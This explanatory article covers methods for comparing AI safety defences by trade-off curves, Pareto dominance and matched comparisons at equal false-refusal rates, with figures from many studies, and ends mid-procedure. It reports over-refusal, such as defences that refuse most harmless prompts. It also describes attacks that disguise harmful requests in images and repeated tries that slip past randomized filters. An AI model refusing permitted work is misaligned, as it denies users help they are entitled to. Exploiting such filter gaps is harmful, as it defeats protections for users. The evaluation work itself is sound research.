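# Comparing AI safety methods by whole trade-off curves and at equal guardrail values

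## Operating points, trade-off curves and dominance

Developers can make a language model less likely to give harmful answers by, for example, retraining it, adding instructions to its prompt, or blocking suspicious requests with a filter. Such methods tend to interfere with harmless use too, so researchers often evaluate them with two metrics. The safety metric is the one the method should improve. A typical choice is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. The guardrail metric is the one that must not get much worse, such as the false refusal rate (FRR), the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Many papers call this over-refusal. Lower is better for both rates. The guardrail metric can also be a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on mathematics problems, for which higher is better.

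Comparing two methods is easy when one of them does better on both metrics. Calling either one better is a problem when method 1 lets fewer attacks through but method 2 refuses fewer harmless requests.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on six openly available models and found many results of this kind. With Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it, Mistral-7B accepted only 1.0% of unsafe prompts. With PriorityGoal, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, it accepted 10.55%. But with Self-Defend it also flatly refused 80.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless questions with alarming wording, and 67.7% of ordinary user queries, compared with 6.0% and 0.0% with PriorityGoal. The paper correctly calls Self-Defend the strongest defender for reducing acceptance of unsafe prompts, and it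 warns about the refusals. A reader who chose a defence for Mistral-7B by that ranking alone would get one that refuses most harmless questions.

Most safety methods have a setting that makes them stricter or looser, such as the threshold above which a filter blocks a request, the strength with which an intervention steers the model's internal activity, or the weight that training gives to safety. Rewording Self-Defend's check could perhaps lower its refusals of safe prompts to 6%, the same rate as PriorityGoal's. One measurement per defence isn't enough to tell how many unsafe prompts Self-Defend would then accept, or whether it would still win.

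A method's operating point is the pair of safety and guardrail values it reaches at one setting. In a sweep, researchers run the method at a range of settings and measure both metrics at each, and the resulting operating points make up the method's trade-off curve. Researchers can then compare methods fairly in two ways. They can compare the whole curves, or they can do a matched comparison, which compares the safety metric at equal guardrail values.

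### Three filters

Take three invented filters, A, B and C. Each screens requests to the same base model (the model to which a developer applies a safety method), and with no filter at all 60% of attacks on that model succeed. Suppose someone has tuned each filter to four false refusal rates and measured the ASR at each:

| Filter | ASR at FRR 2% | ASR at FRR 5% | ASR at FRR 10% | ASR at FRR 20% |
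|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| B | 50% | 35% | 22% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 18% | 17% | 16% |

Each row runs from lenient to strict. A and B respond strongly to their settings, but C hardly responds. Going from 2% to 20% false refusals lowers its ASR by only four points. A filter might behave like this if it recognised one large family of attacks very easily and missed nearly everything else.

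A filter is a binary classifier, which sorts items into two classes. Since long before language models, engineers have drawn a classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of true targets it catches against the share of innocent items it flags by mistake. Here a true target is an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Filter A at FRR 2% brings the ASR down from 60% to 40%, so it catches a third of those attacks; at FRR 20% it catches 87%. Filter C catches 67% and 73% at the same two FRRs. If the filter accounts for all the false refusals, these catch rates plotted against FRR are exactly an ROC curve. It is the trade-off curve turned upside down, with the best corner at the top left instead of the bottom left. Sameni (2025) points out in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that a trained classifier has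 only its threshold left to adjust, which fixes both error rates at once. The theory of comparing ROC curves therefore applies to safety filters with little change.

### Dominance between points

One operating point dominates another if it is no worse on every metric and better on at least one. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, give the usual formal version for metrics that one wants to minimise. Write an operating point as p = (f, a), where f is the FRR and a is the ASR. Then p₁ weakly dominates p₂ if

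f₁ ≤ f₂ and a₁ ≤ a₂,

and p₁ dominates p₂ if, in addition, at least one of the two inequalities is strict. (For a metric where higher is better, put a minus sign in front of it first.) The Pareto front of a set of points consists of those that no other point in the set dominates. Usage differs a little at ties. Ratigan and Cowen (2024), in *The VOROS*, write "dominates" for the weak relation, under which two identical points dominate each other.

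Four of the twelve points in the table are on the Pareto front: C at 2% and 5%, and A at 10% and 20%. None of filter B's points are on it. Someone who cares only about these two metrics has no reason to pick any of the eight points that are off the front.

The same check works on real results, such as Zhang and colleagues' figures for Mistral-7B. Here the safety metric is acceptance of unsafe prompts, the guardrail metric is full refusal of safe XSTest prompts, and "no defence" counts as a twelfth option. Five options are on the front: no defence, LlamaGuard (a separate model that checks the output), Intention Analysis, PriorityGoal and Self-Defend. Self-Defend and PriorityGoal are both on the front, which is why their numbers alone could not rank them. Having no defence dominates two of the defences, ICD, which puts examples of safe answers in the prompt, and Self-Paraphrase, which rewords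 the request. The undefended model accepted 28.0% of unsafe prompts and refused 0.4% of safe ones, compared with 35.0% and 2.4% for ICD and 31.2% and 1.2% for Self-Paraphrase. Some other margins are tiny (LlamaGuard accepted 25.50%, the defence Self-Exam 25.63%), so a rerun could well move a point on or off the front.

A place on the front is a weaker distinction than it sounds. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured whole models in place of add-on defences. Their safety metric is the share of toxic prompts that draw an unsafe answer, and their guardrail metric is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses. On the test set OR-Bench they found:

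| Model | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |

Qwen dominates Llama, so it is better however the two errors are weighted. None of Qwen, DeepSeek and Falcon dominates another. Most people would still choose Qwen over DeepSeek, since it is about half a percentage point worse on refusals but more than 29 points better on harm. That choice depends on how much each error matters, and it is easy here only because the two differences are so unequal. A margin of 0.16 points keeps Falcon from being dominated, on a metric where Al Hasan and Biswas's two judge models (the language models that labelled the answers) disagreed considerably.

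Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03), so models that refuse more are not generally safer. The trade-off that matters for comparing methods is how the two error rates change within a single method as its setting changes.

### Dominance between curves

Filter A has a lower ASR than filter B at every FRR in the table, so A's curve dominates B's. The gap is 10 points at FRRs of 2% and 5%, 7 points at 10%, and 4 points at 20%. Sameni calls dominance global when it holds along the whole curve and local when it holds over only part of it.

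Li and colleagues define a version of dominance that uses only the measured points, so it needs no assumption about what happens between them. One set dominates another if, for every point in the second, the first has a point that dominates it. They also define a looser relation, "better", for sets that share a point or two. The first set is better if every point in the second is weakly dominated by some point in the first, and at least one point in the first is not weakly dominated by any point in the second. A dominates B even under the strict definition.

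When A dominates B, then for any setting of B that someone prefers, whatever their reason, A has a setting that is at least as good on both metrics. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021), a statistics paper, draws the same conclusion for ROC curves: any decision maker would prefer the dominating model, whatever their losses and choice of cutoff.

Although A's curve dominates B's, not every point on A dominates every point on B. A has an ASR of 25% at FRR 5%, and B has an ASR of 12% at FRR 20%, so neither of these points dominates the other. Someone who ran the two filters at these settings could truthfully write that B halves the attack success rate, and readers would prefer B even though it is worse at every FRR.

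Pairings like this are common. Four settings of A and four of B make sixteen one-setting comparisons. In the four where the FRRs match, A's point dominates B's. In the other twelve, neither point dominates, and B has the lower ASR in all six where it runs at the stricter setting. Someone who looks only at ASR can therefore get either verdict by picking the settings. Post hoc selection, choosing the setting or metric to report after seeing the results, makes it easy to pick a pair that gives the verdict they want.

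### Curves that cross

Filter C has half of A's ASR at FRR 2% but twice as much at FRR 20%. If straight lines join the measured points, the curves cross at an FRR of about 8.9%, where both filters have an ASR of about 17.2%. At FRR 5%, A's ASR is 7 points above C's. Between 5% and 10%, A's ASR falls by 2 points for each extra point of FRR and C's falls by 0.2, so the gap closes after 7 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 3.9 points of FRR.

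The straight lines are more than a drawing convention. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, prove that a system can reach any point on the line between two classifiers by tossing a weighted coin for each item. To run filter A at FRR 8.9%, one sends about 78% of requests, at random, through its 10% setting and the rest through its 5% setting. (An attacker who can resend the same request will sooner or later meet the lenient setting, so the average holds only for single attempts.)

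Filter C has the lower ASR at every FRR below the crossing, and filter A has the lower ASR at every FRR above it. Which filter is better overall therefore depends on which part of the FRR range matters to the people who will run it. Provost and Fawcett state that an ROC graph lets one declare a classifier better only when it dominates over the entire space.

The simplest form of preference is a limit on the guardrail metric. C is better for a public chatbot whose operator tolerates at most 5% false refusals (ASR 18%, against 25% for A), and A is better for an internal tool whose operator tolerates 20% (8%, against 16% for C). The limit can also apply to the safety metric. If an ASR of 20% is acceptable, C reaches it at an FRR of 2%, while A needs an FRR of 7.5%. If the ASR must stay below 10%, no measured setting of C meets the limit.

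The other common form is a weight for each kind of error. Suppose the operator thinks one percentage point of FRR is half as bad as one point of ASR, and adds the two with that weighting. A's best setting then scores 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 18, and C's best scores 18 + 0.5 × 5 = 20.5, so A wins. If a point of FRR is as bad as a point of ASR, C wins with a score of 22 to A's 25. In Provost and Fawcett's formula, the relative weight depends on how bad each error is and how common harmful and harmless requests are. Two operators who agree on how bad each error is may therefore rightly choose different filters if their users send different mixes of requests.

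An operator may also split requests between A and C. Sending a third of them through A at its 20% setting and the rest through C at its 5% setting gives an FRR of 10% and an ASR of about 14.7%, slightly better than A's 15% at the same FRR.

The same limit arises in other fields, such as anonymising survey data without ruining it. In *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, Thees, Müller and Templ note that all points on a Pareto front are formally equally valid until someone supplies a preference, and they suggest a maximum tolerable risk as one way to choose. Some researchers prefer to reduce each curve to one number, such as the hypervolume, which is the area of outcomes that the curve's points dominate, up to a fixed bad outcome (the reference point). Such a number ranks A against C, but only because its formula has a preference built into it.

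### Loose uses of the word

Writers on AI safety do not always keep to the strict meaning of "dominate". Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested a permission layer that checks each action a script or AI agent tries to take with its tools, such as deleting a file or running a command. They compared five sets of rules, from P0 (no enforcement) to P4 (the strictest), in 225 simulated runs with deliberately planted unsafe calls:

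| Rules | Unsafe calls blocked | Tasks completed | Harmless calls denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, P1, P2 | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| P3 | 59.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| P4 | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Sigdel and Baral describe P3 and P4 as "dominating on prevention", which is fine in the everyday sense that the strict rules lead on that metric. In the technical sense, one set of rules cannot dominate another if it is worse on any metric, and here the share of completed tasks falls from more than a third to about a fifteenth. Neither the strict nor the lenient rules dominate the other. In the same sentence, Sigdel and Baral accurately call the pattern a frontier. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) uses safer wording for a similar result, calling it a practical trade-off. The defence success rate was 62.5% and over-refusal 5.9% with GPT-5 as the guard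 model, compared with 53.6% and 3.7% with GPT-4o.

In the tool-policy figures, dominance also depends on the choice of guardrail metric. Neither P3 nor P4 dominates the other when the guardrail is completed tasks, but P4 dominates P3 when it is harmless calls denied, because P4 blocks more unsafe calls and denies no more harmless ones. Even this result is uncertain, since Sigdel and Baral's paired test of the extra prevention from P3 to P4 gave p = 0.25, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

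## Tracing a trade-off curve by varying a setting

A sweep takes five steps:

1. Pick the setting to vary, and record the values of all the other settings, which stay fixed.
2. Choose the range of values to try and the spacing between them.
3. Run the method at each value on the same test requests, and measure both metrics.
4. Discard every operating point that another point in the sweep dominates.
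5. Plot the rest, with the guardrail metric on one axis and the safety metric on the other.

The lenient end of the range should be the value at which the method does nothing, which gives the undefended model's operating point. This also checks the code, because a filter that blocks nothing must reproduce the ASR of the model without a filter. At the strict end, researchers can stop once the guardrail value is worse than any operator would accept. They should fix that limit before they look at the safety results, because someone who stops as soon as the favoured method is clearly ahead may miss a crossing of the curves at a slightly stricter setting.

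Equal steps in the setting rarely give equal steps in the metrics. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1, and nine out of ten harmless requests score below 0.05. Nine evenly spaced thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 would all give an FRR of 10% or less, and the sweep would miss the rest of the curve. Choosing thresholds that spread the FRRs evenly works better. If the FRR for each value isn't known in advance, a coarse first pass shows where neighbouring points are far apart, and a second pass fills the gaps.

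The points that step 4 removes are still worth checking. If a stricter value leads to more refusals of harmless requests without stopping more attacks, either the setting does not work as expected in that range or the test set is too small to tell.

### What each extra point costs

| Setting | What a new point needs | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a classifier's score | Stored scores | Stricter values never lower the FRR or raise the ASR |
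| Steering strength | New outputs and new scoring | Often gradual, but can turn back |
| Weight in training | A new training run, then new outputs | Uneven, because each run adds its own randomness |

A threshold takes the least compute to sweep, because the filter scores every test request once and the researcher can then apply any threshold to the stored scores. With 300 harmless test requests, the FRR can take at most 301 values, so a single pass gives the complete curve. A stricter threshold blocks everything a looser one blocks and perhaps more, so tightening it can't lower the FRR or let more harmful requests through.

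Activation steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it produces its answer, and that multiple is called the strength. Changing the strength changes what the model writes, so outputs stored from one strength can't be used to evaluate another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested eight nonzero strengths on 4,418 capability questions for each of 28 pairs of a model and a behaviour, which adds up to nearly a million question runs before any final test.

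Settings that act during training take far more computing time to vary. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, reported about 20 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) per training configuration. Each plotted result averages six runs, so it took about 120 GPU-hours. At that rate, a nine-point curve for one model would take one processor 45 days. Plaut tried two values of the training setting, and sweeps of this kind are usually about as short.

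### Mixing two settings at random

The coin toss from the previous section reaches every point on the straight line between two settings. If filter A uses a fair coin to choose between its 5% and 10% settings, its FRR is the average of 5% and 10%, which is 7.5%, and its ASR is the average of 25% and 15%, which is 20%. More generally, if a share λ of requests goes to the second setting,

f = (1 − λ)f₁ + λf₂ and a = (1 − λ)a₁ + λa₂,

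where f is the FRR and a the ASR.

Mixing can also show that a setting adds nothing. Filter B has an ASR of 50% at its 2% setting. Leaving 60% of requests unfiltered and sending the other 40% through B's 5% setting gives the same FRR of 2% and the same ASR of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50%. A mix of two operating points can even do better than a third that lies on the Pareto front. In the previous section, a mix of A and C had a slightly lower ASR than A's 10% setting at the same FRR.

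If we remove every point that some mix beats, we are left with the lower-left edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. An ROC plot shows this edge upside down, and Provost and Fawcett use it there, as the ROC convex hull, to choose among classifiers. An operator who minimizes a fixed weighted sum of the two errors needs only the settings at the edge's corners. This is because points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the lowest such line that touches the hull always touches it at a corner.

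The averages assume that each attacker tries once. A threshold filter's 5% setting lets through everything that its 10% setting lets through, plus some more. For A, 15% of attacks pass both settings, and another 10% pass only the lenient one. An attacker who resends one of the latter k times, with a fresh coin toss each time, meets the lenient setting at least once with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The ASR is therefore

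15% + 10% × (1 − 0.5ᵏ),

which is 20% after one attempt, 22.5% after two, 23.75% after three, and close to 25% soon after that. Ordinary users who ask once still face an FRR of 7.5%. Against patient attackers the mix is thus worse than A's plain 5% setting, which has an ASR of 25% and a lower FRR. Mixing two different filters carries a further risk, because a patient attacker gets through whenever either filter misses the attack.

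An operator could choose randomly between two settings once per account instead of once per request, which helps until attackers open more accounts. If attackers can retry freely, a fair comparison uses only the measured points, not the lines between them.

### How a temperature sweep reversed a ranking

The sweep had already changed the conclusion of a debate about text generators before the current work on language-model safety. In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped to improve generated text with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network writes text and learns to fool a second network, which learns to tell that text from real text. The standard alternative, maximum likelihood training, teaches a network to predict the next word of real text. Many papers on language GANs reported better sentences but did not measure how varied they were, so a model that repeated one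 good sentence forever would get a perfect score on their tests.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, compared the two approaches on quality and diversity together. They varied the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores for candidate words before the scores are turned into probabilities. A low temperature makes the model choose its most likely words more often, so its sentences get better but more alike.

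One of their tests used artificial text from a randomly built network. Because they knew the source exactly, they could calculate how improbable each model's output was under it. They first set published GAN results on this quality measure beside maximum likelihood at three temperatures:

| Model | Improbability of its output (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
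| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At the ordinary temperature of 1.0, maximum likelihood comes last on quality. At 0.4, with no new training, it beats all four GANs. The GANs' lead could therefore have come from an effectively lower temperature. This does not yet make maximum likelihood the better method, because lowering the temperature also reduces variety, and near zero a model writes the same sentence every time.

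For the full comparison, Caccia and colleagues generated text at a series of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. They found that maximum likelihood beat the GANs over the whole range they examined, on both artificial and real text. Cooperative training, a related method, matched maximum likelihood on the artificial text but fell behind on the real text. If anything, the tuning favoured the GANs, because the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN, built from published improvements, and only a sixth as many for maximum likelihood.

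They chose the temperature range inconsistently. In one comparison on real text, they stopped lowering the temperature when the output had become no more useful for training another model than a count of single words, a limit that does not depend on which method is ahead. On the artificial text, they lowered it until the gap between maximum likelihood and the GANs was evident, which leaves open what happens at lower temperatures.

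De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) replied in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*. Earlier language GANs had started from a model trained by maximum likelihood and changed it only a little, but their new model, ScratchGAN, used only adversarial training. They ran the same temperature sweep and reported results comparable to maximum likelihood on news and Wikipedia text. ScratchGAN did better on one measure of the distance between generated and real sentences on the Wikipedia text. On the news text, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) was much worse, at 154 against 42 for the maximum-likelihood model.

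In a later version of their paper, Caccia and colleagues cited the same work as independent confirmation that maximum likelihood was ahead. The two groups used the same procedure but described the outcome differently, partly because no single metric covers everything that matters in a text. A sweep cannot make up for a weak metric. In an example from De Masson d'Autume and colleagues, a crude model that looks only at short runs of words scored 20.67 on a common quality metric, close to the 20.73 scored by real text, but its sentences were very poor.

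### Guard thresholds against a whole suite of attacks

A single result for a safety filter may reflect a bad threshold that its developers shipped it with. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Blind, Not Weak*, 2026) tested this possibility on five such filters, which they call guards. The guards protected two models that accept text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The researchers disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, some as text and some as images, and counted a request as a successful attack if any of its eleven versions drew a harmful answer.

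Counted this way, attackers succeeded against the best single guard on 66% of requests with Qwen and 82% with InternVL3, while the average success rate over the separate attacks was only 17–20%. Different disguises work for different requests, and a real attacker can pick whichever works.

The way ASR is calculated can even change whether raising a setting appears to strengthen or weaken a defence. SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases a request several times and takes a vote, has a setting for how much it perturbs the request. When Zhang and colleagues raised this setting from 5 to 10, the average ASR per attack fell slightly, from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the ASR over the whole suite rose slightly, from 81% to 83%.

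The threshold sweep itself needed no new answers from the model. Let sᵢⱼ be the guard's score for request i in disguise j, and let hᵢⱼ be 1 if the undefended model answered that version harmfully and 0 if it did not. If the guard blocks every score above a threshold τ, the ASR over n requests is

ASR(τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( [sᵢⱼ ≤ τ] × hᵢⱼ ),

where the square bracket equals 1 when the guard lets the version through and 0 otherwise. The values hᵢⱼ do not depend on τ, so the researchers took them from the run without a guard and computed only the guards' scores afresh.

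They checked the sweep at two settings before using it. With nothing blocked, the attack success rate (ASR) for all five guards was exactly the undefended rate of 89%. At each guard's default threshold, the ASR was within two percentage points of the result from the separate full run.

| Guard | ASR at shipped threshold | Lowest ASR with FRR up to 35% | Lowest ASR with FRR up to about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
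| WildGuard | 76% | 89% | 74% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 89% | 68% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 68% | 57% | 56–57% |
| ThinkGuard | 77% | 89% | 65% |

With an FRR limit of 35%, the best threshold for four of the five guards was the one that blocks nothing. Only LlamaGuard-3 had a poorly chosen threshold, and moving it lowered the ASR by 11 points and raised the FRR by two. Even with an FRR limit of 60%, no guard got the ASR below 56%. Bad thresholds therefore explain little of the guards' weakness here.

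Qwen refuses about 26% of these harmless requests with no guard, so a guard can add only about nine percentage points before reaching the 35% limit. The requests resemble harmful ones, and the same guards would refuse a smaller share of everyday traffic. InternVL3 refuses 59.8% of the set without a guard, so no guard can bring it within the limit. The sweep's results are for Qwen.

The curves are poor because four of the guards read only text. When the attack is in an image, such a guard usually receives only a harmless placeholder, and WildGuard blocked none of the attacks in five of the six kinds of image attack. No threshold can separate attacks from harmless requests if the guard cannot read either.

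Zhang and colleagues also tried each guard in two larger arrangements. In the first, the protected model transcribes any image and restates the request in plain words, and the guard checks the restatement. In the second, the guard checks the original text and the transcript as well. Together with the guards alone and the undefended model, that makes 16 operating points for Qwen, of which four are on the Pareto front:

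| Arrangement | FRR | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 89% |
| LlamaGuard-3 alone | 29.0% | 66% |
| LlamaGuard-3 with both checks | 35.5% | 49% |
| WildGuard with both checks | 83.3% | 43% |

The first steps lower the ASR a lot relative to how much they raise the FRR. The last step raises the FRR by almost 48 points and lowers the ASR by six, a drop smaller than the drift of up to eight points that the researchers saw when they repeated the whole experiment on Qwen.

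### Steering strength under a capability limit

A guard's curve comes from scores that stay the same at every threshold, but steering has no such fixed scores. A steering strength that looks harmless on one set of questions may do damage on another. Raj's study is useful because it separates choosing a setting from testing it.

The study used contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method. For each behaviour, such as sycophancy or refusal, Raj took pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not, and averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the two answers. This gives a direction v for each layer. Steering then adds αv to the activity at one layer, where α is the strength and a negative α pushes against the behaviour. The study covered seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

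Raj chose the layer first, looking only at the behaviour. Raj did a quick scan at strengths of −1 and +1 to find the layer with the largest effect, then tried nine strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at nine layers around it. Raj kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

Raj considered capability only after choosing the layer. At that layer, he picked the strength with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that kept lost accuracy within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three question sets (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag). A strength met a limit if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy showed a loss smaller than the limit on all three sets. A strength of zero was always allowed. Raj then fixed the choice and tested it on new behaviour examples and new capability questions, with no second attempt after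 a failure.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases for each limit:

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with a nonzero strength | Of these, passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effect on behaviour was nearly the same on new data. Across the 109 different nonzero choices, the average gain, measured as the change in the probability of the behaviour's answer, was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data. Most failures at the 1-point limit were in capability. Of the 24 nonzero choices at that limit, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only nine passed the accuracy check.

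Those failures may not all reflect real damage. Raj notes that the strict limit is sensitive to the width of the confidence intervals, so a strength can fail because the test has too few questions. The spacing of the grid probably mattered too. The smallest nonzero strength was 0.5, and in 32 of the 56 cases only a strength of zero met the 1-point limit. A strength of 0.2 might have passed in some of those cases, with a smaller effect.

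Passing on three question sets was also weak evidence that other abilities were intact. At the frozen strengths for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection, fell by 10.2 points on average. That test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. Both results suggest that a curve drawn with the three protected sets as its guardrail understates how much steering harms the model's abilities.

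### Moving along a curve and shifting it

A change to a method can move its operating point along the existing trade-off curve, as a stricter threshold does, or it can shift the curve so that a better safety value is available at the same guardrail value. Only the second improves the method. The safety metric improves in both cases, so we can't use it alone to distinguish them.

Plaut's training experiments show how easily the two can look alike. They use AI agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the agent must raise a patient's dose of a drug, but the instructions don't specify the new dose. A safe agent should find it out before changing anything. A second language model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

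Plaut trained four openly available models with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of outputs and teaches it to favour the better one. Some versions learned from pairs ranked by safety, some from pairs ranked by helpfulness, some from one set and then the other, and some from pairs ranked by the average of the two scores. Plaut repeated each kind of training at two values of β, the setting that limits how far training moves a model from its starting point.

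Plotted as changes in safety and helpfulness from the starting model, the results fell near a downward straight line that accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Versions that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, roughly in proportion. Safety training followed by helpfulness training kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against helpfulness training alone. This result is at a different point on the same line, with correspondingly less helpfulness, so the safety score alone is not enough to show that this order of training is a better method. Training on both goals at once also gave a result on the line.

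The line does not come from overlap between the two scores. Plaut removed the references to safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, and the two scores were almost unrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01). The line is also not the limit of what is possible. With the same model as judge, GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, well above the untrained Llama 3.1 8B's scores of 2.25 and 1.39.

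The result comes from one training method on one benchmark, so it is uncertain how far it extends. The scatter around the line is also wide enough to hide a small shift. The programme that trained on both goals had far fewer usable pairs than the others, so its results may have stayed on the line because it had too little data.

The guard experiments in *Blind, Not Weak* show both kinds of change. Rewording the instruction that asks the model to restate a request lowered the ASR from 45% to 28% but raised the FRR from 63.5% to 78.5%. *Blind, Not Weak* describes the result as a stricter classifier, not a better one. Adding SemanticSmooth behind WildGuard with both checks lowered the ASR from 43% to 30%, while the FRR stayed at about 84%. This looks like a real shift, but it was tested with only one guard and one model, and the p-value of 0.04 was not corrected for multiple comparisons. The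 combination is still useless in practice because its FRR is so high.

### What a sweep misses

Some methods have no setting to vary. PriorityGoal, the safety instruction from the previous section, is fixed text, so it gives only one operating point. A researcher can still compare that point with another method's curve. The fixed method is worse as it stands if any point on the curve dominates it. If its point lies beyond the curve, it is better at that guardrail value, but the comparison doesn't show which method is better at other values. Randomly mixing the fixed method with the undefended model extends the point to a line, though the problem of repeated attempts still applies.

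Rewriting the text gives more operating points, but they have no natural order from lenient to strict. One rewording changed ASR by 17 points, which suggests that wording can matter as much as many numerical settings. Two teams that test nominally the same prompt-based defence in different words may be testing quite different operating points.

With other settings, raising the value does not always move the behaviour in the same direction. Raj had a language model score free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the steered behaviour. For sycophancy, the average rose as expected, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, it was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering against hallucination also increased it. For refusal, negative steering lowered the average from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive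 steering also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. A sweep that tried only one direction, or only the two extremes, would misrepresent such a setting. Labelling each plotted point with its setting and letting the curve double back is safer than assuming that a larger value is stricter.

Keeping other settings fixed leaves a larger gap. Raj measured the effect on behaviour at nine layers but the loss of capability only at the chosen one. Another layer might have had a slightly weaker effect on behaviour with a much smaller loss of accuracy, and the study could not have found it. The traced curve therefore covers only some of the possible settings. Trying nine strengths at each of nine layers would take 81 measurements of both metrics, and the Pareto front of all 81 could not be worse than the front of any single layer. Zhang and colleagues' threshold sweep has the same limit because it covers the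 guards on their own but not the arrangements that add a transcript.

Fixed settings also weaken any claim that no good operating point exists. None of the 30 combinations of guard, arrangement and model in *Blind, Not Weak* reached an ASR of 40% or less with an FRR below 70%. But the paper points out that an empty region in a grid shows only that the region is hard to reach, and adding SemanticSmooth produced a lower ASR than any in the grid. The threshold sweep covered every possible value for each of the five guards, so it supports the stronger claim that, within that test, no threshold can do better than the curves show.

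## Comparing methods at an equal guardrail value

A matched comparison gives every method the same guardrail limit and asks how good its safety metric can get within that limit. For a method with setting s, false refusal rate f(s) and attack success rate a(s), the quantity to compare is

V(g) = the minimum of a(s) over all settings s with f(s) ≤ g.

V(g) is the lowest ASR the method can reach while its FRR stays at or below g. Method 1 is better than method 2 at the limit g if V₁(g) < V₂(g). If higher values of the guardrail metric are better, as with accuracy, the condition becomes f(s) ≥ g.

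Raising g can never make V(g) worse, because a looser limit permits every setting that a tighter one permits. An operator can instead limit the ASR and minimise the FRR. If V₁(g) < V₂(g), method 1 is also better when the ASR limit is V₁(g), because it meets that limit with an FRR of at most g, while method 2 needs an FRR above g.

The condition is f(s) ≤ g rather than f(s) = g. The two give the same result for most methods, because the best permitted setting is also the strictest permitted one. But some methods get worse on both metrics when set too strictly, and for those, requiring f(s) = g would pick a needlessly bad setting.

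### Reaching the limit with a threshold

A list of scores is enough to set a filter's threshold. The researcher scores n harmless requests and sorts them by score. If the FRR may be at most g, the filter may block at most k = gn of them, rounded down. The threshold is then the (k + 1)th highest score, and the filter blocks only requests that score above it. With 300 harmless requests and a 5% limit, k is 15 and the threshold is the 16th highest score. Statisticians call this threshold a quantile of the scores.

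Each filter gets its own threshold, chosen using the same set of requests. One filter's threshold may be 0.3 and another's 0.9, but the difference doesn't matter because their scores aren't on a common scale.

Tied scores can make a limit unreachable. If a filter gives 40 of the 300 requests its top score of 1, a threshold of 1 blocks nothing and any lower threshold blocks at least 13.3%. The filter can block exactly 5% only by blocking some of the tied requests at random.

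Refusals by the base model also count towards the limit. Suppose the model, like Qwen in the previous section, refuses 78 of the 300 harmless requests (26%) with no guard, and the limit is 105 (35%). The filter may then block 27 of the 222 requests that the model would answer. Blocking any of the other 78 doesn't add to the total, so the right threshold is the 28th highest score among the 222. Allowing the filter only 27 blocks among all 300 would use up part of the allowance on requests that the model refuses anyway, and would make the filter look weaker than it is.

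### Searching for a steering strength

With steering, every new strength needs new outputs, so the researcher has to search for the one that reaches the limit. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, steered three models towards three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). Language models judged how strongly each reply showed the trait and how coherent it was. The trait score takes the place of the safety metric here, with higher values better, and coherence is the guardrail metric. Their procedure for a given target coherence was:

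1. Start with the range of strengths from 0 to 10.
2. Try the midpoint and measure the average coherence of the replies.
3. If coherence is above the target, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half.
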